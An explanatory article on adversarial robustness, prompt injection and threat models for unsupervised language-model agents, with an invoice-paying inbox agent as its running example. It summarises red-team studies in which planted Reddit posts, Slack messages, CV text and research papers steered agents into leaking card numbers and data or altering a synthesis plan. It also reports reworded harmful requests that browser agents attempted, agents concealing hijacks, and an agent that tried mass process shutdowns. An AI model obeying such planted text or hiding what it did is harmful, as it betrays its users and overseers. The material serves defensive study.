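# Adversarial robustness and threat models for language model agents that act without human oversight

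## Agents, attackers and threat models: the basic ideas

Adversarial robustness is how well a system behaves on inputs designed to make it fail. The subject drew wide attention around 2013, when researchers found that image classifiers with excellent test scores would mislabel pictures after changes too slight for a person to see. In those experiments, the only harm was usually a wrong label. Language models are now at the core of products called agents, which read mail, browse the web, write code and spend money, often with nobody checking each step. An agent's error can result in a mistaken payment or a deleted file. People disagree about how urgent this makes the problem and what would count as solving it.

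### The agent loop

Engineers used the word "agent" loosely for years. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function that the software around the model can carry out at the model's request, such as searching a folder or sending an email.

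*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, carries out a task. The surrounding software first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will process, from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. It converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model generates new tokens, and the software converts them back into text, which is either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it is a tool request, the software carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, and one task can involve hundreds of tool calls.

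The model only writes text, and ordinary software handles all interaction with the outside world. The prompt also grows with each round. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence added in the second round is still there in the fortieth, unless the software has replaced the history with a summary.

Suppose a small firm runs an agent on its inbox overnight. The agent reads all incoming mail and attachments, searches the company's files, answers suppliers and pays invoices under $2,000. Nobody at the firm checks its work until morning, so its replies and payments are unattended actions, meaning they take effect before anyone reviews them. Its privilege (what it is technically able to read, change, send or spend) covers the mailbox, the files and limited use of the bank account.

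When an invoice for $1,400 arrives, the model writes a request to search for the matching purchase order. The software runs the search and adds the order to the prompt. The model then writes a request to pay, and the software passes it to the bank and adds the bank's confirmation to the prompt as text.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The firm's instructions, the supplier's invoice, the purchase order and the bank's confirmation all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. Some of that sequence is untrusted content, which is anything an agent reads that an attacker could have written or altered. Anyone who knows the firm's email address can add such content. A prompt injection is an attack in which a third party plants instructions in untrusted content to redirect the agent.

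Developers try to keep the stream organized by dividing it into roles. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how special markers label one stretch as the developer's instructions, another as the user's message and another as a tool's output. Each role has a different degree of authority. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat a tool's output as information, not as commands. Codex uses a similar system, with roles that Bolin lists in descending priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Even the guidance on when to ask the user's permission reaches the model as a message in the prompt.

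These markers are themselves tokens, and the model follows them only because it was trained to. Web developers faced a similar flaw in the 1990s, called SQL injection, and found a better solution. A site that pasted a visitor's text straight into a database command, written in the query language SQL, let the visitor write part of the command. Developers now use parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and pass the visitor's text separately, so the database engine cannot execute that text whatever it contains.

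*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why the parameterised query, a defence against SQL injection, has no equivalent for prompt injection. A database engine processes commands and stored values differently, so a parameterised query can keep them separate. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers can train it to favour instructions over data, or mark the passages that are data, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between the two. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused-deputy attack, someone with few rights induces a program with many rights to use those rights on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary program that has this flaw, but David C doubts that they can fully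 repair a language model.

To measure part of what goes wrong, Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity while it processed identical passages under different role markers, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the marker. On injected text, the probes' readings matched the role the text imitated rather than the role on its label, so text that sounds like a user produces much the same internal state as text that carries the user's marker. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% in the group where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% in the group with the most. This is a correlation, but the researchers could take the readings before the model had generated any of its answer.

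Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model might resist an attack. It might identify a passage as coming from a web page and treat any command inside it as data, however the command is worded. Or it might match the passage to attacks from its training, which helps little against new kinds of attack. Ye and colleagues think that current models rely mostly on matching. If they are right, a model can do well on a published set of attacks and still lack the boundary that the role markers are supposed to provide.

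Researchers have not settled how deep the problem goes. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that represents instructions and data in one shared space with no enforced separation. The proof warrants caution until other researchers have checked it. Even if the proof holds, it applies only to models of that design and does not rule out a defence that stops nearly every attempt. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) takes a milder position, treating separators, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that creates no hard boundary. It regards a real boundary as an open research problem, and the candidates it lists include blocks of data that cannot act as instructions and external software that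 decides which content may authorise an action.

### Adversarial examples and the worst case

Planted instructions are a recent kind of adversarial example. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a machine learning model err. The post's best-known illustration is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after someone makes a small, calculated change to the pixels. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted the same definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, and thought the field was too preoccupied with tiny changes of that sort. On their reading, an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, and it need not be special in any other way.

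Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that an adversarial example need not resemble any innocent original, and that a mistake is judged against correct behaviour, which may differ from what a human observer would have perceived. He also notes that the attacker may fail, which is why it makes sense to measure an error rate on adversarial examples. For agents, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. Correct behaviour is harder to determine for an agent than for a classifier. A photograph either shows a panda or does not, but whether the inbox agent should have paid a particular invoice depends on what the firm had ordered and what it still owed.

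Ordinary testing measures average-case performance. The tester draws random inputs of the kind the system normally meets and counts the errors. Worst-case performance is performance on the most damaging input an attacker could supply. Suppose the inbox agent handles 200 messages a night and mishandles one ordinary message in 10,000. The firm can expect a mistake about once in fifty nights, and a trial on 1,000 old messages would find no mistakes about nine times in ten. Now suppose a fraudster finds a wording that reliably makes the agent pay a false invoice, and sends it every night. The agent fails on nearly all of his messages but still handles more than 99% of its mail correctly. Goodfellow made the same point about classifiers, noting that an attacker can search for one input the classifier gets wrong and then submit it repeatedly.

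*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives a more extreme case. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a test on a million of them has less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails.

The difference is easy to write down. Let f be the model, x an input, y the correct output and L the loss, a number that is larger the worse the model's output is. Average-case loss is the expected value E[L(f(x), y)] over ordinary inputs. Worst-case loss puts a maximum inside the expectation:

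E[max L(f(x′), y)]

Here x′ ranges over every input the attacker could put in place of x. In work on images, researchers usually restrict x′ to pictures within a small distance of x. For an agent that reads mail, x′ can be anything a stranger could write.

A few hundred random samples give a fair estimate of an average, but finding the worst case would require searching through all possible emails. Nobody can do that, so researchers report the strongest attack they found, and the true worst case may be worse. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) built test cases in which they knew a harmful input existed, and the best automated text attacks of the time failed to find it. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect either a robust model or weak attacks.

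### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, but the two differ in who attacks and who is harmed. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words an input so that the model breaks its developer's rules, for example by explaining how to build a bomb. The harm may fall on strangers. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and the honest user is usually the victim. Carlini and colleagues drew this distinction in their 2023 paper, giving the example of a hostile message that makes a virtual assistant leak its user's email. They add that a third party may face tighter constraints than a jailbreaker, who doesn't need stealth.

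An attack can harm people other than its direct victim. David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, and a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter gets a bad ranking, and the other candidates are put at an unfair disadvantage.

Writers use the term prompt injection in different senses. Willison (2024), who did much to popularise it, complained that people kept applying it to jailbreaks. His test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is whether an application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from somebody else. By this test, a user can also carry out prompt injection, by slipping instructions into the prompt of an application that somebody else built. However, OWASP and MITRE, whose catalogues of attacks are standard references in computer security, classify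 jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, as the security vendor Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out.

The narrower terms are more useful for the inbox agent. An employee who gets it to write something its developer forbids is jailbreaking it. A supplier who sends an attachment containing an instruction to forward the firm's price list is attempting an injection. This counts as injection even though the supplier exchanges messages with the agent much as a user would, because the agent works for the firm and the firm would bear the loss.

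Some attacks need no planted instruction. *A Trembling House of Cards?* (Mo, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to map attacks on agents, describes twelve hypothetical attack scenarios for a general-purpose assistant. In one of them, sellers post fake reviews and misleading product descriptions, and the assistant recommends inferior goods. A forged invoice with a plausible order number would work on the inbox agent in the same way. The invoice is an adversarial example because someone designed it to cause a mistake, but even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could pay it.

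### What a threat model states

Employees, suppliers and forgers attack in different ways, so calling an agent "secure" is incomplete without saying which of them it is secure against. A threat model states which attackers a defence covers, what they want, know and can do, and what the defence guarantees. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence and divide the assumptions about the attacker into goals, knowledge and capabilities.

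The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. A fraudster wants the inbox agent to pay money into his account, a competitor wants the price list, and a vandal may be content with any damage. The guide's example is malware detection, where a defender may care a great deal about malicious programs that pass as harmless but very little about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

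An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box access, where he knows everything about the model, including its parameters, to black-box access, where he knows nothing about it and can at most send inputs and watch the results. The guide recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have followed this rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, since the nineteenth century. A defender may still keep a secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. The wording of a warning in the agent's prompt is a poor secret, because users have repeatedly got models to reveal their prompts.

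A threat model sets limits on the attacker's capabilities. An attacker without limits could rewrite the language model's parameters or corrupt the software that supplies its input, and no way of handling hostile input would help. For the inbox agent, a reasonable starting point is an attacker who can send any number of emails with any attachments but cannot log in to the firm's systems.

The guide requires all this because a scientific claim must be open to refutation by experiment, and without a threat model, claims about defences tend to be "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". If the inbox agent's vendor says only that the agent resists prompt injection, the vendor can dismiss any successful attack as one the product was never meant to stop. If the claim is instead read as a promise to withstand every attack, a thief who empties the account using the administrator's password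 refutes it. A narrower claim would be that no outsider who can only send email, even one who has read the agent's full instructions, can cause a payment to an account that is not on the firm's list of suppliers. A tester could refute this by causing one such payment while staying within the stated limits, as the guide requires. An attack outside those limits may be well worth knowing about, but it does not break the defence.

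Carlini and colleagues also require the testers in any such test to act as adaptive attackers, who study the defence and change their attack in response. Old attacks are a weak test because their inventors tuned them against other defences. Goodfellow explained the problem in terms of who moves first. A defender who moves second can train on the attack and usually wins, but defending becomes extremely difficult when the defender moves first and the attacker can adapt. A firm that deploys an inbox agent has moved first, and everyone who writes to the agent afterwards can study its replies.

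## The argument that autonomous action makes robustness urgent

Several groups of researchers have concluded that, for agents, robustness should come before autonomy. They seldom set out all of their reasoning in one place, but it comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies already deploy models that take consequential unattended actions, and such models will take more of them.
2. These models read content that attackers can write, and some attackers will find it worth trying.
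3. Such content can steer the models.
4. Greater capability does not by itself end this.
5. The software, people and rules around the model do not yet prevent the harm.

Therefore, developers need to make agents robust before anyone gives them wide authority.

"Wide authority" means enough privilege that a single successful attack could cause a loss the owner could not easily absorb or undo. The inbox agent has fairly narrow authority over the firm's bank account because it can't pay more than $2,000 at a time. It has wider authority over confidential files because the firm can't take back a leaked price list.

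Each premise rules out a way to avoid the conclusion. If models only wrote text for people to read, a reader might catch the mistake. If an agent read only its owner's notes, outsiders would have no way to attack it. If models will become resistant to attack simply by becoming more capable, firms can wait for better models. If the bank blocks every fraudulent payment, it hardly matters that the agent ordered one. The fourth and fifth premises depend on the current state of technology, so they could become false while the other three remained true.

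The conclusion also depends on an unstated sixth premise, the judgement that the expected harm outweighs what owners would gain by delegating sooner. A firm might reasonably accept a few stolen payments a year if the agent saves it a clerk's salary.

### How the argument developed

For years, researchers who studied adversarial examples could name no obvious victims. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Nicholas Carlini says that the altered photographs that fooled early image classifiers were "not a real threat", though they pointed to a weakness in all machine learning. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues listed defence against a real attacker as only one of three common reasons for studying robustness. *Ares* (2022), which presents a simulated contest between attackers and defenders, cites a survey in which most organisations knew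 about adversarial examples but lacked tools to handle them and thought the subject looked "futuristic". The paper attributes this partly to researchers, most of whom had studied threat models that gave practitioners little reason to worry.

Connecting language models to other software gave attackers a reason to target them. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) called prompt injection by third parties "indirect prompt injection" and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They also described how an email assistant could spread a worm by reading a message with planted instructions and sending those instructions to other people's assistants.

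The paper by Greshake and colleagues already contains most of the five-premise argument. They expected a move towards "more autonomy and less human oversight", and they thought attackers would have an economic incentive because the method needs less skill, money and knowledge of the model than earlier attacks on machine learning. They found that effective defences were lacking and doubted that users could watch every step an application takes. Their evidence was qualitative, and they did not measure attack success rates. They tested Bing Chat on local web pages to avoid exposing other users. However, they report that their planted instructions often worked at the first attempt, even when they contained spelling mistakes.

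Other researchers soon made similar forecasts. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a paper on automated jailbreaks, described the immediate harm from its attacks as small but forecast that the risks would grow as systems began to act on what models write. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), from the research non-profit FAR AI, predicted a new class of security vulnerabilities in assistants with access to email and shared files. By then there were working examples. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had used a web page to make ChatGPT leak a password.

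In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that robustness was becoming "increasingly critical" because models could now take harmful actions in the real world. They cited a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor, in which a message in a public channel of Slack, a workplace chat service, caused Slack's AI assistant to reveal data from private channels. They also supported the fourth premise in part, observing that making models larger and training them on more data had improved robustness little, if at all. Their experiments complicated that premise, however, because many attacks failed when a model had more time to reason.

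A month later, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, tested the first three premises on publicly available agents. They set up a website for an invented refrigerator and placed posts on Reddit that directed agents to it. In all 10 trials in which agents arrived through Reddit, they handed over the credit card number and address the researchers had given them. When the researchers sent agents straight to the site, the attack failed all 10 times, which suggests that the agents extended their trust in Reddit to sites it linked to. The attacks required no understanding of machine learning, and the crudest posts worked best.

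The perfect score covers only agents that had already reached a planted post. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often an agent doing an ordinary task would come across one, because that would have meant flooding busy forums with hostile posts. Their results show that outsiders could steer commercial agents in early 2025, but not how much money an attacker could have expected to make.

### Agents and self-driving cars

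Zaremba and colleagues compare making an agent reliable to making a self-driving car that avoids accidents. In both cases, a company hands control to a learned system whose mistakes take effect before anyone can correct them. But they note that agents also face adversaries, who are "rarely present in the self-driving case".

They give no figures for attacks on cars, but people clearly have less motive to deface a road sign than to plant instructions on a web page. Defacing a sign means going to the road and risking arrest, usually with nothing to gain from a crash, while an attacker can plant instructions from another country and may get a credit card number.

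One of the main ways to show that a car is safe is to point to its record, but this difference makes a good record weaker evidence for an agent. If a fleet completes n journeys without a crash, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its crash rate is below about 3/n, so 30,000 such journeys support a claim of less than one crash in 10,000. The rule assumes that future journeys will be like past ones. Fog doesn't get thicker because a car drives badly in it, but attackers look for whatever an agent handles worst, which breaks that assumption. A firm therefore learns very little about attacks from 30,000 correctly handled emails.

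Attacks can also hit many agents at once. A planted web page can target every agent that reads it, regardless of location, and agents that run on the same model are likely to be vulnerable to the same attack.

A crash is also easier to recognise than an agent's failure. Zaremba and colleagues found that even human evaluators often struggled to agree on whether a model's answer to a harmful request broke the rules. *Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacks against language models is making no progress, attributes part of the difficulty to the models' generality. They were not designed for one well-defined task, so it is unclear what a defender should secure.

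In one respect, agents are easier to protect than the comparison with cars suggests. Most office work can wait, so the inbox agent can hold a doubtful invoice until morning. A car in traffic has to decide immediately, and stopping suddenly can itself cause an accident. The inbox agent's owner can also restrict payments to known suppliers, while a car maker cannot restrict who steps into the road.

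Carlini and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper that imagining an adversary is a good way to find out how a system copes with the worst possible situation. An engineer may want to know this about a car even if nobody will ever try to make it crash. For an agent that reads email from strangers, the same test also gives an idea of what a real attacker could achieve.

### Everyday harm and catastrophe

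The everyday version of the argument concerns theft, leaks and sabotage, and it needs only the five premises. Greshake and colleagues set such harms apart from "futuristic" risks, such as AI systems that seek power. Attackers could already cause these everyday harms with 2023 technology, and had reason to. The losses can be severe for the victim, but they are usually limited. A bank can refund a payment and a firm can restore deleted files from a backup, although neither can take back a leaked secret. The sensible response is to match an agent's authority to the loss its owner can bear.

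The catastrophic version of the argument needs at least three more premises. First, the agent must have abilities or access that could cause harm on a vast scale, such as control of critical infrastructure. Second, someone who wants to cause that harm, which most thieves do not, must be able to reach the agent. Third, one or a few successful attacks must be enough to cause the disaster, with nothing interrupting the chain of events in between.

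One of Li and colleagues' tests shows how much these extra premises matter. A planted research paper caused a chemistry agent to replace a harmless compound in its synthesis plan with a highly toxic one. The result is alarming, but the agent produced only a plan. Mass harm would also have required a laboratory to carry out the plan without noticing the substitution, and someone to use the product as a weapon.

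Carlini and colleagues stated the third extra premise conditionally. They noted that some alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, believe that sufficiently advanced language models must be aligned to prevent an existential risk to humanity. If so, they wrote, an attack that made such a model misaligned "even once would be devastating". They did not endorse this belief, and added that today's models face practical security risks whether or not such advanced models ever arrive.

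*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave's essay for FAR AI, describes a route to catastrophe that needs no outside attacker. Many proposals for aligning a powerful AI system rely on a helper model to train or check it. One common helper is a reward model, which learns from human ratings to predict how highly people will rate an answer. Developers then train the main system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

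Training pushes the main system towards answers that the reward model scores highly, whether or not they are good. An answer that the reward model scores far too highly is an adversarial example, even though the training process produced it rather than a person. If the reward model or another helper model in an alignment scheme has such weaknesses, the main system may learn to exploit them and end up with goals its designers never intended.

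Gleave subjectively rates this risk as high when the helper's scores drive the training, and as low to medium when the helper only audits the main system, which then gets no direct reward for fooling the helper. But a developer who has spent heavily on a system will probably respond to a failed audit by adjusting the training and trying again, not by discarding the system. Each new attempt gives the system another chance to pass an audit it should fail.

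Helpers may not become robust just by getting good at their jobs. Gleave's evidence for this comes from KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Researchers at FAR AI and elsewhere trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and this opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Playing Go is very different from judging a language model's answers, but the result shows that a system can be superhuman in ordinary play and still lose to an opponent trained to exploit its weaknesses.

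The essay gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve robustness before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that they will solve it later, and a 35% chance that they never will. Gleave uses "transformative AI" to mean systems on which a large part of the world economy would come to depend. "Solved" means only that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. The essay presents these estimates, made in March 2023, only as one group's guesses.

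Gleave mainly fears that a fooled helper system will produce a misaligned main system. He also worries that an aligned system might fail to restrain hostile AI systems if others can trick it. He does not expect exploitation of AI systems to cause catastrophic harm directly, so his essay is weak support for the idea that hijacked office agents will cause a disaster, though people sometimes confuse that idea with his concerns.

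The version of the argument about catastrophe requires less robustness in one way, because a defence against catastrophe can let small failures through. Gleave imagines a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for reaching the destination and takes away 10 for a crash, but wrongly gives 3 points for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on road signs. An attacker could use the stickers to make the passenger late, but the car would still lose 10 points for crashing. A firm worried about fraud needs a stricter defence, because thieves can profit from small failures.

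### Objections to the inference

Someone could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion. One reason is that robustness may not be the only way to prevent the harm. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* asks how a company could stop customers from misusing dangerous models without solving adversarial robustness. It treats training the models to always refuse as only one possible approach. Gleave himself is more enthusiastic about alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable models than about making models robust. He compares this to limiting what a computer program is allowed to do rather than fixing every flaw in it.

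This objection succeeds if the conclusion is that developers must build models nobody can fool. However, an easily fooled model inside strict software limits could still make a robust agent. The five premises support requiring robust agents, but they don't establish how developers should build them.

Even a very important problem can be better left until later. Gleave doesn't recommend waiting to work on robustness, but his essay contains two good reasons to wait. Companies and governments will spend far more on robustness once the economy depends on AI, and by then AI systems may do some of the research, which would make it cheaper.

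The reply is that both benefits will arrive when people already depend on vulnerable systems and attackers have better tools. Gleave's own example is cryptography, where codebreakers kept breaking ciphers for decades. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, while the standard adopted in 2001 is still thought to be secure in practice. Better ciphers did come, but they did not protect the messages people sent in the meantime.

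The urgency also depends on how soon owners plan to give their agents more authority, since they can delay that step until the agents are robust enough. If the firm keeps the inbox agent's payment limit at $2,000, it has much less reason to hurry than if it plans to raise the limit to $200,000 next month.

Companies already have commercial reasons to make their agents robust. Gleave noted in 2023 that people were not yet losing large sums to attacks on AI, but expected those reasons to get stronger as companies deployed profitable but vulnerable systems. A company whose shopping agent gives away card numbers will lose customers, so it may not need outside pressure to fix the problem.

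That is plausible for thefts that customers notice and can trace, but less so when the damage falls on other people. Li and colleagues also got agents to send phishing emails from a user's account to the user's contacts, who were not customers and so could not punish the agent's maker by cancelling a subscription. Buyers also have trouble telling a robust agent from one that has been lucky, and they won't pay extra for robustness they can't recognise. Carlini said in his talk that he could determine within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model.

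Carlini counts more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years, mostly about images, with very limited progress. This record suggests that a strong financial incentive may not produce a solution quickly. It does not prove that commercial effort will fail, because academic papers are not the same as a large company's security budget.

**Ordinary errors may cost more than attacks.** Which costs more depends on how often attackers try and how often they succeed. The inbox agent from the previous section makes an ordinary mistake about once in fifty nights, or seven times a year. If each mistake costs $300, the firm loses about $2,100 a year. It loses almost as much from a single false invoice just under the payment limit. If a fraudster succeeds less than once a year, the firm should worry more about ordinary mistakes, but a fraudster who succeeds every night for a week takes nearly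 $14,000.

Carlini gives a partial reply in his talk. If someone who is trying to cause a particular failure cannot do it, chance is not going to cause it either, so defending against attackers also protects against freak accidents. This holds only if the testers attack as well as anyone could. The argument also applies only to the worst failures. A model could withstand every attack on the firm's bank account and still misfile one email in twenty.

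A firm may not be able to tell from its own records whether an error was caused by an attack. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that defenders often cannot tell whether a model is under attack or has received a new but genuine input. For example, a false invoice that the firm writes off as a clerical error may have been a successful fraud.

**Work on today's models may not transfer to later ones.** Carlini and colleagues left open in 2023 whether lessons from older attacks and defences would carry over to language models. Gleave notes, as a limitation of his essay, that most research has studied present-day systems, usually image classifiers under small pixel changes, while alignment is mainly concerned with more advanced future systems.

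This objection has little force against the everyday version of the argument, because today's models are the ones with access to people's mailboxes and bank accounts. It is a serious objection to the catastrophic version, because training that protects one model against known attacks may be worthless for a successor that works differently.

Some of the work should last longer, including privilege limits that do not depend on the model they contain, and good testing habits. Carlini illustrated the need for such habits with a defence published at a leading computer security conference. The classifier was 92% accurate on normal images, and its designers' own attack did not reduce that accuracy. Carlini changed one character in the attack code, and accuracy fell to 5%. He advised the alignment researchers in his audience to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples.

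## What changes when outputs become actions that nobody reviews

The case for urgency starts from the premise that models already take consequential actions unattended and will take more. People can still be involved before and after each action. For example, someone at the firm set up the inbox agent and chose its payment limit, and someone will look at its records in the morning.

### Approval, interruption and audit

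People can oversee an agent before it acts, while it works or after it has finished. With approval, the software holds a requested action until a person accepts or rejects it. With interruption, a person watches the agent and can stop it. With audit, a person reads the record afterwards. Only approval guarantees that a person reviews every action before it happens. Someone watching the agent may notice a bad action too late to stop it, and an auditor can find it only after it has happened.

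Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier emails the inbox agent to say that the supplier has changed banks. The agent updates its records, pays three open invoices of $1,900 each into the new account, and then sends the fraudster the firm's price list on request. A clerk who had to approve each step could have prevented all of this, provided she noticed that the account was new. If she was only watching, she might have spotted the first payment and stopped the agent before it sent the other $3,800 and the price list. If she reads the log the next morning, she can't get the price list back, but she can ask the bank to recall the money and correct the records before the next invoice arrives.

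An audit mostly protects the firm against the next attack, and only if the auditor can tell from the log that something went wrong. Three payments to a familiar supplier, for amounts the firm really owed, look like a normal night's transactions.

### From bad answers to bad actions

A chatbot's bad answer usually does no harm until a person acts on it. If the clerk had asked a chatbot where to send the money and it had given her the fraudster's account number, she would still have had to make the payment herself. She might have remembered speaking to the supplier the day before, or wondered why the account was in another country. People often miss such clues, but she would at least have had a chance to catch the error using information the model lacked. An agent's request goes to software, which may check only whether the agent has permission to make it.

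An agent's speed matters more when nobody reviews its actions before they take effect. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from the AI-testing non-profit METR, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They can also act on many things at once. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a long session in which Anthropic's coding agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of running software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check stopped the commands, but a person glancing at the screen every ten minutes could easily have been too late.

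Agents also repeat their mistakes. A clerk who has paid four odd invoices may become suspicious at the fifth, but the inbox agent handles it with the same model that accepted the first, and the fraudster's notice may still be in its prompt.

The owner of a hijacked agent may not find out for a long time, particularly if she relies mainly on a summary the agent wrote, because the agent can write a misleading one. In a 2026 red-teaming competition, participants tested agents by attacking them and had to conceal the hijacking from the user.

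Without a human reader, more depends on the model's own refusals. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but early tests suggested that this training carried over poorly from chat to agents. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2025) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. In 47 of them, the agent had to write something harmful and usually send or post it. The other 53 required a series of actions that were mostly harmless individually but harmful together, such as repeatedly guessing the password to someone's account. The researchers built imitation websites for most of the tasks so that the agents wouldn't harm real people.

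In tests by Kumar and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 12% of harmful requests as a chatbot but attempted 74% of the corresponding tasks as a browser agent, without a jailbreak. After people reworded the requests, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 behaviours, and an agent built on o1-preview, an early reasoning model, attempted 63. The agent figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. The browser versions of the requests also contained practical details that the chat versions lacked, such as an address to write to. The researchers suspected that refusal training had included too few examples of agents at work.

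Coding agents show a similar gap. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) summarises an experiment by Saha and colleagues in which placing a model inside a coding agent multiplied the attack success rate by 1.6 on average. In projects with several files, about 75% of attempts succeeded. Companies have since replaced the models in the BrowserART study, so its numbers don't show how often current agents comply, but they do show that a developer cannot test a model in chat and assume it will behave the same way with a browser. In all these tests the user was the attacker, so they measure resistance to misuse, not to prompt injection.

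### How much agents already do alone

People often cite METR's time horizons as evidence of growing autonomy. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which it added to its chart in December 2025. METR (2026) calculated in January that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

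However, a time horizon measures task difficulty, and METR warns against reading it as the length of time an agent can act autonomously. An agent may finish a five-hour task in much less than five hours, and it may run unattended for far longer than its horizon. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, if a clerk would need ten minutes for each of the inbox agent's 200 messages, they are a ten-minute task done 200 times, and the firm could leave a fairly weak model alone with them all night.

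Horizons also vary greatly with the kind of work. METR's note on the limits of the measure (2026) put them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker where success depends on judgement. When models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

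Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from internal data published by OpenAI and Google that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can handle, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, owners have less reason to delegate long, messy projects. But an owner can leave an agent unsupervised whether or not it is good at its work, so records of how people use agents are better evidence for the premise.

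The most detailed records come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code and a sample of 998,481 tool calls that other companies' products made through Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest stretches of work grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users had doubled and newcomers used the agent differently.

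Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of stretches compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that many people replace approval with active monitoring. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that go wrong more often.

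In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. That month it also made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In auto mode, a separate classifier model examines actions that could do damage and blocks those it judges too dangerous, but no person reviews the actions it lets through. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps on those plans.

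The tool calls from other companies' products give a broader but less precise picture. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People had some involvement in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. Some of these may have been tests, because Anthropic could not tell whether a financial trade, for example, really took place. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, where programmers can often restore an earlier version of a file. The inbox agent would have a much higher share of irreversible actions, because it sends emails and pays bills overnight.

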